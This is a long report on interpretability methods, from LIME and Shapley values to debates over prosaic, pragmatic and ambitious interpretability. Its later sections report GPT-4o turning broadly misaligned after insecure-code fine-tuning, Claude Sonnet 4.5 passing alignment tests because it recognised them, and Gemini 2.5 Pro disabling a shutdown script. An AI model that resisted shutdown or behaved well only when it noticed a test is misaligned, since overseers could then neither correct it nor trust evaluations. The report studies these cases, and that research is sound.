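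### Shapley values

The other well-known black-box method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In interpretability, they divide the change in the model's output among the features of the input. According to *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026), Lundberg and Lee combined Shapley values with LIME's surrogate approach in SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

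Suppose a model's output is 0.1 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both. A's contribution depends on whether we add it before or after B, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over both orders.

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
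| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, which is the total change from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* contains the features that come before *i* in that order. The values always sum to the total change, a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and two features with identical effects get the same value.

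However, the values don't show how features work together. In the example, A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The Shapley values split the extra 0.2 equally between A and B, so they don't show that it comes from the combination. Similarly, in the politeness example, each phrase in a message with both phrases has a Shapley value of 0.5, whether the network requires both phrases or either one is enough to make the message polite.

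| Rule the network follows | LIME weight, all versions equal | LIME weight, closer versions count more | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either phrase is enough | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both phrases are necessary | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The more local version of LIME separates the two rules because it concentrates on what happens when a single phrase is removed. The four outputs also differ between the rules, so the Shapley values lose information that black-box access had already provided.

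The other drawback is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features, which means more than a million runs for a text of 20 words. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### Broken sentences and stand-in models

Both methods usually work by deleting parts of the input, and the results can be unlike anything in the model's training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to such fragments, which distorts the explanation of the original sentence.

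To fix this, they have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps so that every altered version reads naturally, while keeping the remaining words unchanged. An earlier method let a language model paraphrase the sentence freely, but a paraphrase changes several things at once, so nobody can tell which of them changed the prediction. Half of the new versions are meant to preserve the classifier's original label, and the other half to change it.

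Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 sentences with classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They measured how well each method ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important, on a scale where chance gives 0.5. For sentiment, their method scored 0.681, which was 34% higher than ordinary LIME and slightly higher than the 0.665 for integrated gradients, a white-box method. For judging whether sentences were grammatical, the scores were 0.598 and 0.540, so even the better method wasn't far above chance.

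These scores measure how well the explanations agree with people, not how accurately they describe the model. A correct explanation of the religion classifier would highlight "Posting", a word no sensible annotator would choose. With fluent replacements, a word's weight also depends on what Claude wrote in its place. Fluent replacements probably make the altered inputs fairer tests, but this experiment isn't strong evidence that they make the explanations more faithful.

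Another complaint is that the results are unstable. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey, lists variation from sampling as a disadvantage of model-agnostic methods, since two runs with different random deletions can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought weighting the samples made LIME fairly robust to this. Later researchers evidently disagreed, because Mihaila and colleagues list a series of variants of LIME designed to reduce the variation, for example by choosing the altered versions in a fixed way. Taking more samples reduces random variation but not sensitivity to σ. In the politeness example, 0.5 and 0.2 are both correct answers to slightly different questions, so researchers need to report how local their explanation is.

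Critics also object that LIME explains the surrogate, not the model. *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (2019) notes that such explainers only approximate a black box, often imperfectly. In the politeness example, the equally weighted surrogate scores the original message 1.25, although the network's output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model may be too irregular for any simple surrogate to approximate, even near one input. They reply that researchers can measure the surrogate's error on the altered inputs and report it with the explanation.

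Exact Shapley values avoid this objection because the calculation uses the model's own outputs. But like any black-box result, they would be identical for the two politeness networks, even though the networks have different circuits.

### Attribution for language models

The practical case for black-box methods is stronger now than in 2016, because many of the most capable language models are available only through their developers' interfaces. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) argues that this rules out gradient-based methods and makes altering the inputs the main way to explain closed models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) makes a similar point about commercial decision-making systems, and warns that a model's own explanations, such as its chain of thought, are often unreliable.

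Randomness is one difficulty that language models create and a sentiment classifier doesn't. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant sentence. If a researcher runs the prompt once with the sentence and once without it, there is a 9% chance of getting "yes" with it and "no" without it. The sentence's Shapley value would then be 1, although it has no effect. Repeating every run many times would mostly solve this but would take much more computation. Naudot and colleagues find that researchers have to trade speed against both agreement with the exact Shapley values and the guarantees.

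Even without repetition, the amount of computation is a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues used between 5,000 and 15,000 altered inputs for one explanation, which is manageable for a small classifier but demanding for a large language model. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow and LIME as faster but less precise. It compares models' explanations of their own answers with the features that drive those answers. An earlier version of this comparison used SHAP and covered only about 100 examples, while a LIME-based version covered tens of thousands.

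*RoPE-LIME* instead queries the closed model only once, to get an answer. A smaller open model then calculates how probable that answer would be after various changes to the prompt. This costs far less than querying the closed model repeatedly, and it gives the researcher probabilities to work with instead of a comparison between pieces of text. But it makes the surrogate objection much harder to answer. The scores show which parts of the prompt affect the smaller model's probabilities, and the closed model could have produced the same answer for other reasons. To check, a researcher would have to run at least some of the altered prompts on the closed model.

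Even accurate scores may leave out what people most want to know about a language model. *TRUE* (2026) objects that Shapley methods pick out influential parts of the input one by one, without describing how the model's reasoning fits together or when it would fail. For example, if a model solves a word problem, the scores might show that it used both numbers in the question, but not whether it added them before or after converting the units.

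### Two looser meanings

People also call research "model-agnostic" when they expect its findings to hold for many kinds of model. Bereska and Gavves used the word this way once, and this sense also fits Colognese and Jose's hope that their account of objectives would apply to networks of any architecture. Only the findings need to be independent of the model, so the method can be fully white-box, as Colognese and Jose's maze probes were.

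In the third meaning, "model-agnostic" covers studies of language models through their behaviour alone. Like LIME, these studies don't use the model's internals, but they needn't produce scores for parts of an input. Their methods also don't work on every model, since an image classifier, for example, can't answer a leading question. Their conclusions may be about a single chatbot.

| Example | Works on any model, from inputs and outputs | Result should hold across architectures | Studies a language model's behaviour alone |
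|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, used on one image classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Colognese and Jose's account of objectives | No, their probes need activations | Yes, they hope | No |
| A test of whether one chatbot's answers drift towards a number in the prompt | No, it needs a system that reads prompts | No | Yes |

Each example is model-agnostic in only one sense. The LessWrong comment that listed the four names didn't specify which. The behavioural sense seems most likely, since Tan's post was largely about studying language models without examining their internals, but a reader outside that forum would probably think of LIME.

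The three meanings also differ in substance by this report's test. A claim that a result holds across architectures is false if there is an architecture where it doesn't hold. Such an exception wouldn't count against LIME's explanation of a single prediction, which is wrong only if the surrogate is an inaccurate description of the explained model near that input.

### Concepts without access to the model

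In its established sense, "model-agnostic" describes what access a method needs, while "concept-based" describes the units of the explanation, so a method can be both. The combination is desirable because words and patches of pixels often make poor explanations. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, imagine a classifier that labels someone a young adult, and an explanation that highlights the person's teeth. The highlight doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the teeth being white or to the smile. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar limit. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no patch will explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image.

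The obvious black-box test is to change the concept and nothing else. For a text, this means writing a counterfactual, the text as it would have been if one thing had been different. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of restaurant reviews that paid workers edited in this way. They made what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent, and kept everything else the same. For example, a worker might change "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter" and keep the review's praise for the lobster. The dataset grew from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled each text for the four concepts and rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept matched the editor's instructions.

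The effect of a concept *C* on a model *f*, for one review, is the difference

*f*(review with *C* changed) − *f*(original review).

The average over many reviews is called the causal concept effect. Comparing existing reviews that praise the service with ones that criticise it would give a different number. Restaurants with good service also tend to have good food, so part of the difference would come from the food.

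Abraham and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict a review's star rating and measured how much its prediction changed when a concept in the review went from negative to positive. They could compare this with the change in people's ratings for the same kind of edit.

| Concept | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
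| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The researchers consider the two sets of numbers well aligned, and the order of the concepts is the same. But the classifier reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do, perhaps because it learned from reviews in which good service and good food went together. This explanation of the classifier is in human concepts and uses only inputs and outputs.

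Hand-written counterfactuals are expensive, so Abraham and colleagues mainly wanted to use them to check cheaper methods. For each review, they compared a method's estimate of a concept's effect with the measured effect, in direction, in size, and in both together. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, their crude baseline used another real review whose four labels matched the desired ones, and subtracted one output from the other. This baseline did best overall, and only two of the other methods matched the best score on any measure. An adapted version of TCAV was among those that did worse.

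The comparison wasn't entirely even. The baseline was given both the direction in which the concept was supposed to change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV was given neither. The result shows that information about the other concepts in a text can be more useful than access to the model's weights, but because of this difference it doesn't show that gradients are useless for this purpose.

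Abraham and colleagues call all the methods they tested model-agnostic because they "separate the explanation from the model", which is also how Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the idea. Yet their overview lists TCAV as needing the model's weights, so their usage leaves out the part of the original definition that treats the model as a black box. TCAV is model-agnostic in that it leaves the original network unchanged and works on many different networks, but it doesn't work on a model that can be accessed only through an interface.

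### Counterfactuals written by language models

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) replaced the paid editors with ChatGPT. They told it to change one concept in a review and hold fixed any others that might distort the comparison. The resulting texts don't depend on the model being explained, so a researcher can generate them once and run them through every model they want to explain. For example, a company could use one set of texts to compare several hiring models for gender bias.

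Since generating text is slow, they also developed a matching method that can be up to 1,000 times faster. It searches a collection of existing texts for one that resembles the counterfactual, using a similarity measure they trained on examples from ChatGPT.

They tested both approaches on the CEBaB reviews, using all 24 possible changes (six for each of the four concepts) and five models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table gives each method's error relative to the human-written counterfactuals, averaged over the models and three distance measures.

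| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one text | Error averaging ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human-written edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, with no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Their trained matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| The CEBaB baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| A random review with the right value for the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

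Generated texts roughly halved the baseline's error. Matching improved on the baseline only slightly, largely because the collection seldom contained a close match. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection, the matching error with one text fell to 0.09. This setup is unrealistic, but it suggests the similarity measure itself worked well.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard called order-faithfulness. If a method ranks the effect of gender on a hiring model above the effect of experience, gender's true effect must be larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, and that one can always construct a case where methods based only on observed data fail. The proof depends on the approximate counterfactuals producing the same predictions, on average, as real changes to the concept would. A rewrite that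 made the waiter friendly and the whole review more enthusiastic wouldn't satisfy that condition. The standard also requires the researcher to supply a correct list of the concepts involved and how they affect each other.

Restaurant reviews are a fairly easy case because they are short and involve only four concepts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) add in *LIBERTy* that human edits are only guesses at what the reviewer would have written, so they generate the original texts as well. They start with a causal model in which some concepts affect others. A language model then uses a template and a description of the writer to turn a set of concept values into a text, such as a CV. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update whatever depends on it, keep every random choice the same, and generate the text again. If education affects work experience in the causal model, changing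 a candidate's education can also change the work experience in the CV.

Explanations can then be compared with an exact answer, at least for artificial texts. Toker and colleagues built three datasets, on diagnosing diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence, and tested explanation methods on five models. Matching did best overall when it used representations from a model trained on the same dataset. In Gat and colleagues' experiments, generating texts had clearly worked better than matching, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the data. Even the best methods left a lot of room for improvement.

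The datasets can also show what a model responds to. Models trained on the artificial CVs reproduced the effects that the researchers had built into the data. Some general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, judged the CVs almost the same way when the researchers changed a candidate's demographic details. Toker and colleagues suggest that the developers' later training may have suppressed the models' sensitivity to these details. Because the test is black-box, it can't show whether GPT-4o still represents a candidate's race or sex internally, or would use it in a different kind of task.

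## Prosaic, empirical and pragmatic interpretability

Research that uses language models' behaviour to learn what they believe or how they reason has no obvious name. Many readers associate "model-agnostic" with LIME, and "high-level" may suggest a search inside the network. Researchers keep proposing new names because each one has associations that somebody dislikes.

### Tan's case for "prosaic"

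In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan says he cares about low-level mechanics only as far as they help explain high-level thinking. By that standard, he found mechanistic interpretability disappointing. He thought the circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small was still the most interesting one found in a language model. He argued that if the field's methods worked well, researchers would already have mapped many circuits in open models with seven billion parameters. Researchers also couldn't agree on what a feature is or how to extract one.

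Tan based some of this on his own work. He tried to build circuits from sparse autoencoder features, and concluded that existing autoencoders might not be good enough. He also looked for the circuits behind refusals in a small Gemma model and found little of interest. Six months of one person's research is weak evidence about a field, and Tan partly blames poor motivation and a lack of mentorship. The shortage of circuits in larger models is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on his experience.

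He also pointed out that deployed AI systems increasingly combine a model with tools and other software, so an explanation of a single network covers less and less of what people use.

Tan defined prosaic interpretability as an approach to understanding model internals that builds its ideas from observation and doesn't rely heavily on an existing theory of neural networks or intelligence. His main examples were three lines of work by Owain Evans and collaborators, the first of which was the Reversal Curse. The "Two-Hop Curse" work found that models often fail to combine two facts they learned separately unless they write out their reasoning. "Connecting the Dots" found that models can work out things their training documents only imply.

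He compared mechanistic research to curing diseases by understanding every gene, and prosaic research to testing treatments. Doctors inoculated people long before the germ theory of disease. The comparison is fair but limited, because human biology hardly changes between trials, whereas developers replace their models every few months. A behavioural pattern with no known cause may not appear in the new model.

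### The objection about inputs and outputs

Under Tan's definition, this research should produce an understanding of internals, but his examples barely examine them. The participant who objected to this on LessWrong said the researchers in the Evans studies do three things: they find a general statement about which outputs follow from which inputs, they fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) without asking what this does to its internals, and they occasionally speculate about the internal structure behind the result.

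The participant thought input-output behaviour is the only thing we fundamentally care about in a language model, and that studying internals is just one way to understand it. On this view, researchers who can find a true and useful generalisation without studying internals might as well skip that step, so the participant wasn't complaining about the research.

Tan conceded the point about internals, but replied that understanding how outputs depend on inputs (functional understanding) counts as interpretability even without understanding the model's components (representational understanding). He also likened activation patching and steering to fine-tuning, since all three produce a modified model. That parallel is looser, because patching h₁ in the politeness network teaches us about h₁, but fine-tuning a model only shows how the new data changed its behaviour, not where in the model the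 change happened.

Tan's reply seems right if interpretability means explaining why a system behaves as it does. "The model can't name the composer because its training text always put the composer's name first" explains a behavior through the training data instead of a component, and an experiment can refute it.

The other names proposed in the discussion each solve part of the problem. "LLM behavioural science", "science of evals" and "model psychology" don't imply that researchers have looked inside the model, but they also drop the word "interpretability". One commenter regretted that people who make unscientific claims about language models as spiritual entities had adopted "LLM psychology". "Cognitive interpretability" refers to thinking but doesn't specify whether the evidence comes from inside or outside the model. "Empirical interpretability" excludes very little, since patching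 attention heads is empirical too. "Prosaic" recalls "prosaic alignment", which some people use for safety techniques that would work only on current AI.

### The Reversal Curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They used invented celebrities, so that the model couldn't already know the answers:

1. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
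2. They wrote some facts with the name first and others with the description first, with 30 facts in each group and 30 paraphrases of each fact. A further group appeared in both orders, to teach the model that facts can be reversed.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences.
4. They asked about the one-order facts in both directions, with questions that weren't in the training data.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
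|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The figures are for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. When the researchers gave the model a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. The result was the same with other model sizes, another model family and a larger dataset. But when a model reads "A is B" in its prompt, it can infer "B is A", so the problem lies in what it learns from training.

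Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. It succeeded only 33% of the time when asked to name the child of a parent it had identified, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

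Neel Nanda argued at the time that the result was unsurprising from a mechanistic point of view. If a network stores a fact as a look-up table entry from A to B, getting from B to A requires a separate entry. This explanation fits the behaviour well, but others would too, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looks inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. Two kinds of training can achieve this. One hides words in a sentence and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. The other puts a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the complete sentence, and trains an ordinary left-to-right model on the complete one. On facts about invented celebrities, models trained the first way answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly and models trained the second way answered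 45.0%, compared with almost none after standard training. Accuracy fell to zero when the name that the reverse question asks for was never hidden during training, so the models seem to need practice at predicting that name.

A model that passes might have a single representation of the fact that works in both directions, or it might have stored the reversal separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for 20 facts with those for their reversals and found the two remained far apart. They then trained linear probes to recognise the difference between a fact and its reversal. In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't tell this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the other model, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject.

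This suggests that there are two entries, roughly as Nanda had guessed, which no test of accuracy could have revealed. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change one entry to see whether the other stayed the same. They also acknowledge that the two could be linked non-linearly.

The curse is weaker in newer models but has not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Multiple-choice questions were no harder in reverse for any of the 13 models, which suggests that the models store the association but have trouble retrieving it.

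These results don't show that GPT-5 would pass the original test. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of each fact, whereas a fact from Wikipedia may appear in both orders in GPT-5's training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. By changing the training data recipe, they raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks. The curse therefore isn't an unavoidable limit of left-to-right models, although much earlier research had suggested it was.

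### Emergent misalignment

A second behavioural discovery from Evans's group led to research on internals more quickly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment.

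Their controls ruled out the simplest explanation, that insecure code itself causes the broad misbehaviour. The misbehaviour didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter, and the researchers learned this without examining any activations.

Researchers couldn't tell from behaviour what the fine-tuning had changed. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They found several features that they associated with misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the effect most strongly. Steering with this feature could make a normal model misaligned or reduce a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour. Researchers can therefore measure and alter a cause of the misbehaviour,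 and may be able to use it as a warning sign before the misbehaviour becomes obvious.

After narrow fine-tuning, some questions also draw far more bad answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded *before* the fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that fine-tuning caused on the training prompts and those it caused on the evaluation questions. This would help explain why narrow fine-tuning affects answers to other questions, but it doesn't by itself show that the shared shift causes the bad answers.

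Researchers had to notice the misbehaviour before they could look for the features behind it, and this order matters for Tan's argument. The kind of study he prefers found the phenomenon and some of the conditions under which it occurs. Sparse autoencoders, which he had found disappointing, then helped to locate a cause.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

A year after Tan's post, one of the best-known mechanistic teams made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) said they had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. They now begin with a "North Star", an important step towards making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They then choose a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that should show whether they are getting closer. If success on the task wouldn't convince them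 that they had made progress, they look for a different one.

Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might also contain something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could produce the misaligned behaviour rather than uncover it. They doubt this happened, but the same problem affects concept vectors in general.

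The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it would have learned faster if it had used proxy tasks from the start. It measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. Testing autoencoders on actual tasks was more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but less useful when researchers already know what they want to study.

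Another principle, "method minimalism", is to try the simplest technique first. The team applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without looking at any activations.

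Nanda and colleagues say plainly that this broader programme isn't mechanistic interpretability, and that the label doesn't matter much. But they also offer one of the clearer schemes for sorting the work, based on two separate questions:

| | Aims at understanding | Aims at something else |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, in a broad sense | Steering a model so that it stops noticing tests |
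| Doesn't use internals | Reading a chain of thought to explain a behaviour | Most standard machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top-left cell and now also accepts work in the other two cells that involve internals or understanding. Tan's functional understanding belongs in the bottom-left cell, which Nanda and colleagues call black-box interpretability. They evidently agree with him that interpretability research need not examine internals. The original objection was still reasonable, because Tan's first definition had placed the work in the top-left cell.

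### The defence of ambition

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that major discoveries come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his theory would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. They think too many researchers already do it, though they find it hard to tell how many are attempting complete reverse engineering.

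*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) is the main reply. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own view. He wants to understand neural networks fully, and compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of printing messages to guess what has gone wrong. He argues that understanding mechanisms would help most where behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. This understanding should also be more likely to carry over to future systems, or at least to help us notice when a safety technique is about to stop working.

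He denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with those an explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he knows, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit, which has about two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, with recent circuits from his own group. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages taken over general training text. However, his group had to train new models designed to have simple circuits. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, which it would have to do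 to answer Tan's complaint about seven-billion-parameter models.

A commenter asked what "ambitious" means. No person could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and even a reliable answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. Backup heads make this hard. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than simple methods give, the commenter thought the work might as well be called pragmatic.

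Another commenter answered that the two approaches differ in how they might fail, which seems better to me than a definition. If developers keep adjusting a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may end up with a model that still deceives in ways the probe misses. Someone who understood why the probe stopped detecting deception would have a better chance of noticing.

### How researchers use the names now

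The contrast between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability spread quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a research agenda and connects it with people as different as Nanda, David Chalmers and Been Kim, who helped develop TCAV. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes a debate between the two camps and proposes a third approach, which would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The information the assistant uses would have to pass through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The assistant would need an ambitious understanding of the model to give answers that serve pragmatic purposes.

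*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* adds "curiosity-driven" to the list of framings and proposes another standard, whether experts can use an explanation to find and correct a model's errors. The term "ambitious interpretability" was still in use in June 2026, when it appeared in the title of a report on a statistical physics workshop. By then someone had also proposed "introspective interpretability".

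Researchers who study the phenomena that Tan admired often use older words. Coda-Forno and colleagues call their work on the Reversal Curse a "minimal mechanistic study". Calderon and colleagues call theirs "behavioral" and "model-agnostic", meaning that it applies to both closed and open models. Readers can tell from these words what kind of evidence to expect, which they can't from "prosaic".

"Pragmatic" doesn't either, because it is mainly a standard for choosing projects. The *Shallow Review* defines it partly by lightweight tools such as steering and probing, but Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method, including ambitious reverse engineering, if it demonstrably worked on an important task. They count reading a chain of thought and subtracting a steering vector as equally good examples, although these need different access to the model and support different claims.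 By this report's test, calling either study "pragmatic" adds nothing substantive to a description of what the researchers did.

The standard still affects which studies get done. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability has to compete with black-box methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Nanda and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was.

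That reply works for tasks of this kind but not for all the team's examples. A vector with the wrong label can still change behaviour usefully, as the politeness vector contaminated by message length did, and a correct account of a circuit may currently have no use. Success on a task is evidence for an explanation only if the explanation predicted the success and its rivals didn't.

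## Experiments that compare the approaches

Since 2025, several groups have tested methods from different approaches on the same task, such as detecting a concept, steering a model or finding a model's hidden behaviour. Their results help show whether the choice of approach affects what researchers find.

### Detecting and steering concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of concept direction on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took sets of 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training responses that contained it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary ones. There were two tasks:

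- Detection: decide whether a passage contains the concept. Some test passages use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that react to the word alone. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.
- Steering: make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*).

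The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model produce incoherent text about the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
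| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

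Prompting, the only black-box steering method in the table, clearly outperformed the white-box methods. This isn't very surprising, since developers train models like Gemma to follow instructions. But a successful prompt doesn't show how Gemma represents the concept.

The detection scores of sparse autoencoders depended heavily on how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing it with the training examples instead of the public label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Poor labels therefore probably caused much of the original gap, and Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels were partly responsible. But choosing a feature that detects the concept better didn't improve steering.

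Linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, as Zou and colleagues had found for utility. The difference between average activations, a common shortcut for making concept activation vectors, also did much better than LAT, the method from representation engineering. However, Wu and colleagues paired the examples for LAT at random, so in about half of the pairs both examples contained the concept or both lacked it. The difference within such a pair does not measure the concept. When Zou and colleagues studied processes such as lying, they used matching prompts, which avoid this problem. The gap is therefore more likely due to the choice of pairs than to a difference between concept-based work and representation engineering.

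Counting words scored 0.914 without using Gemma's activations, because text written by a language model to include a concept tends to contain telltale words. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a direction matches Gemma's own representation.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders. They relabelled features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. On several of the sites, the best-matched features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

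This comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders, because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. Prompting scores rose too, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Still, the gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the grade for including the concept, so the original labels had made autoencoders look worse than they are.

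Researchers also disagree about whether such correlations are a good way to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that methods relying mainly on statistical selection are not optimal for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised by how well statistical selection worked for them. Their full procedure also checks how a feature affects the model's output, but omitting that check lowered performance only modestly.

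### Detecting harmful intent

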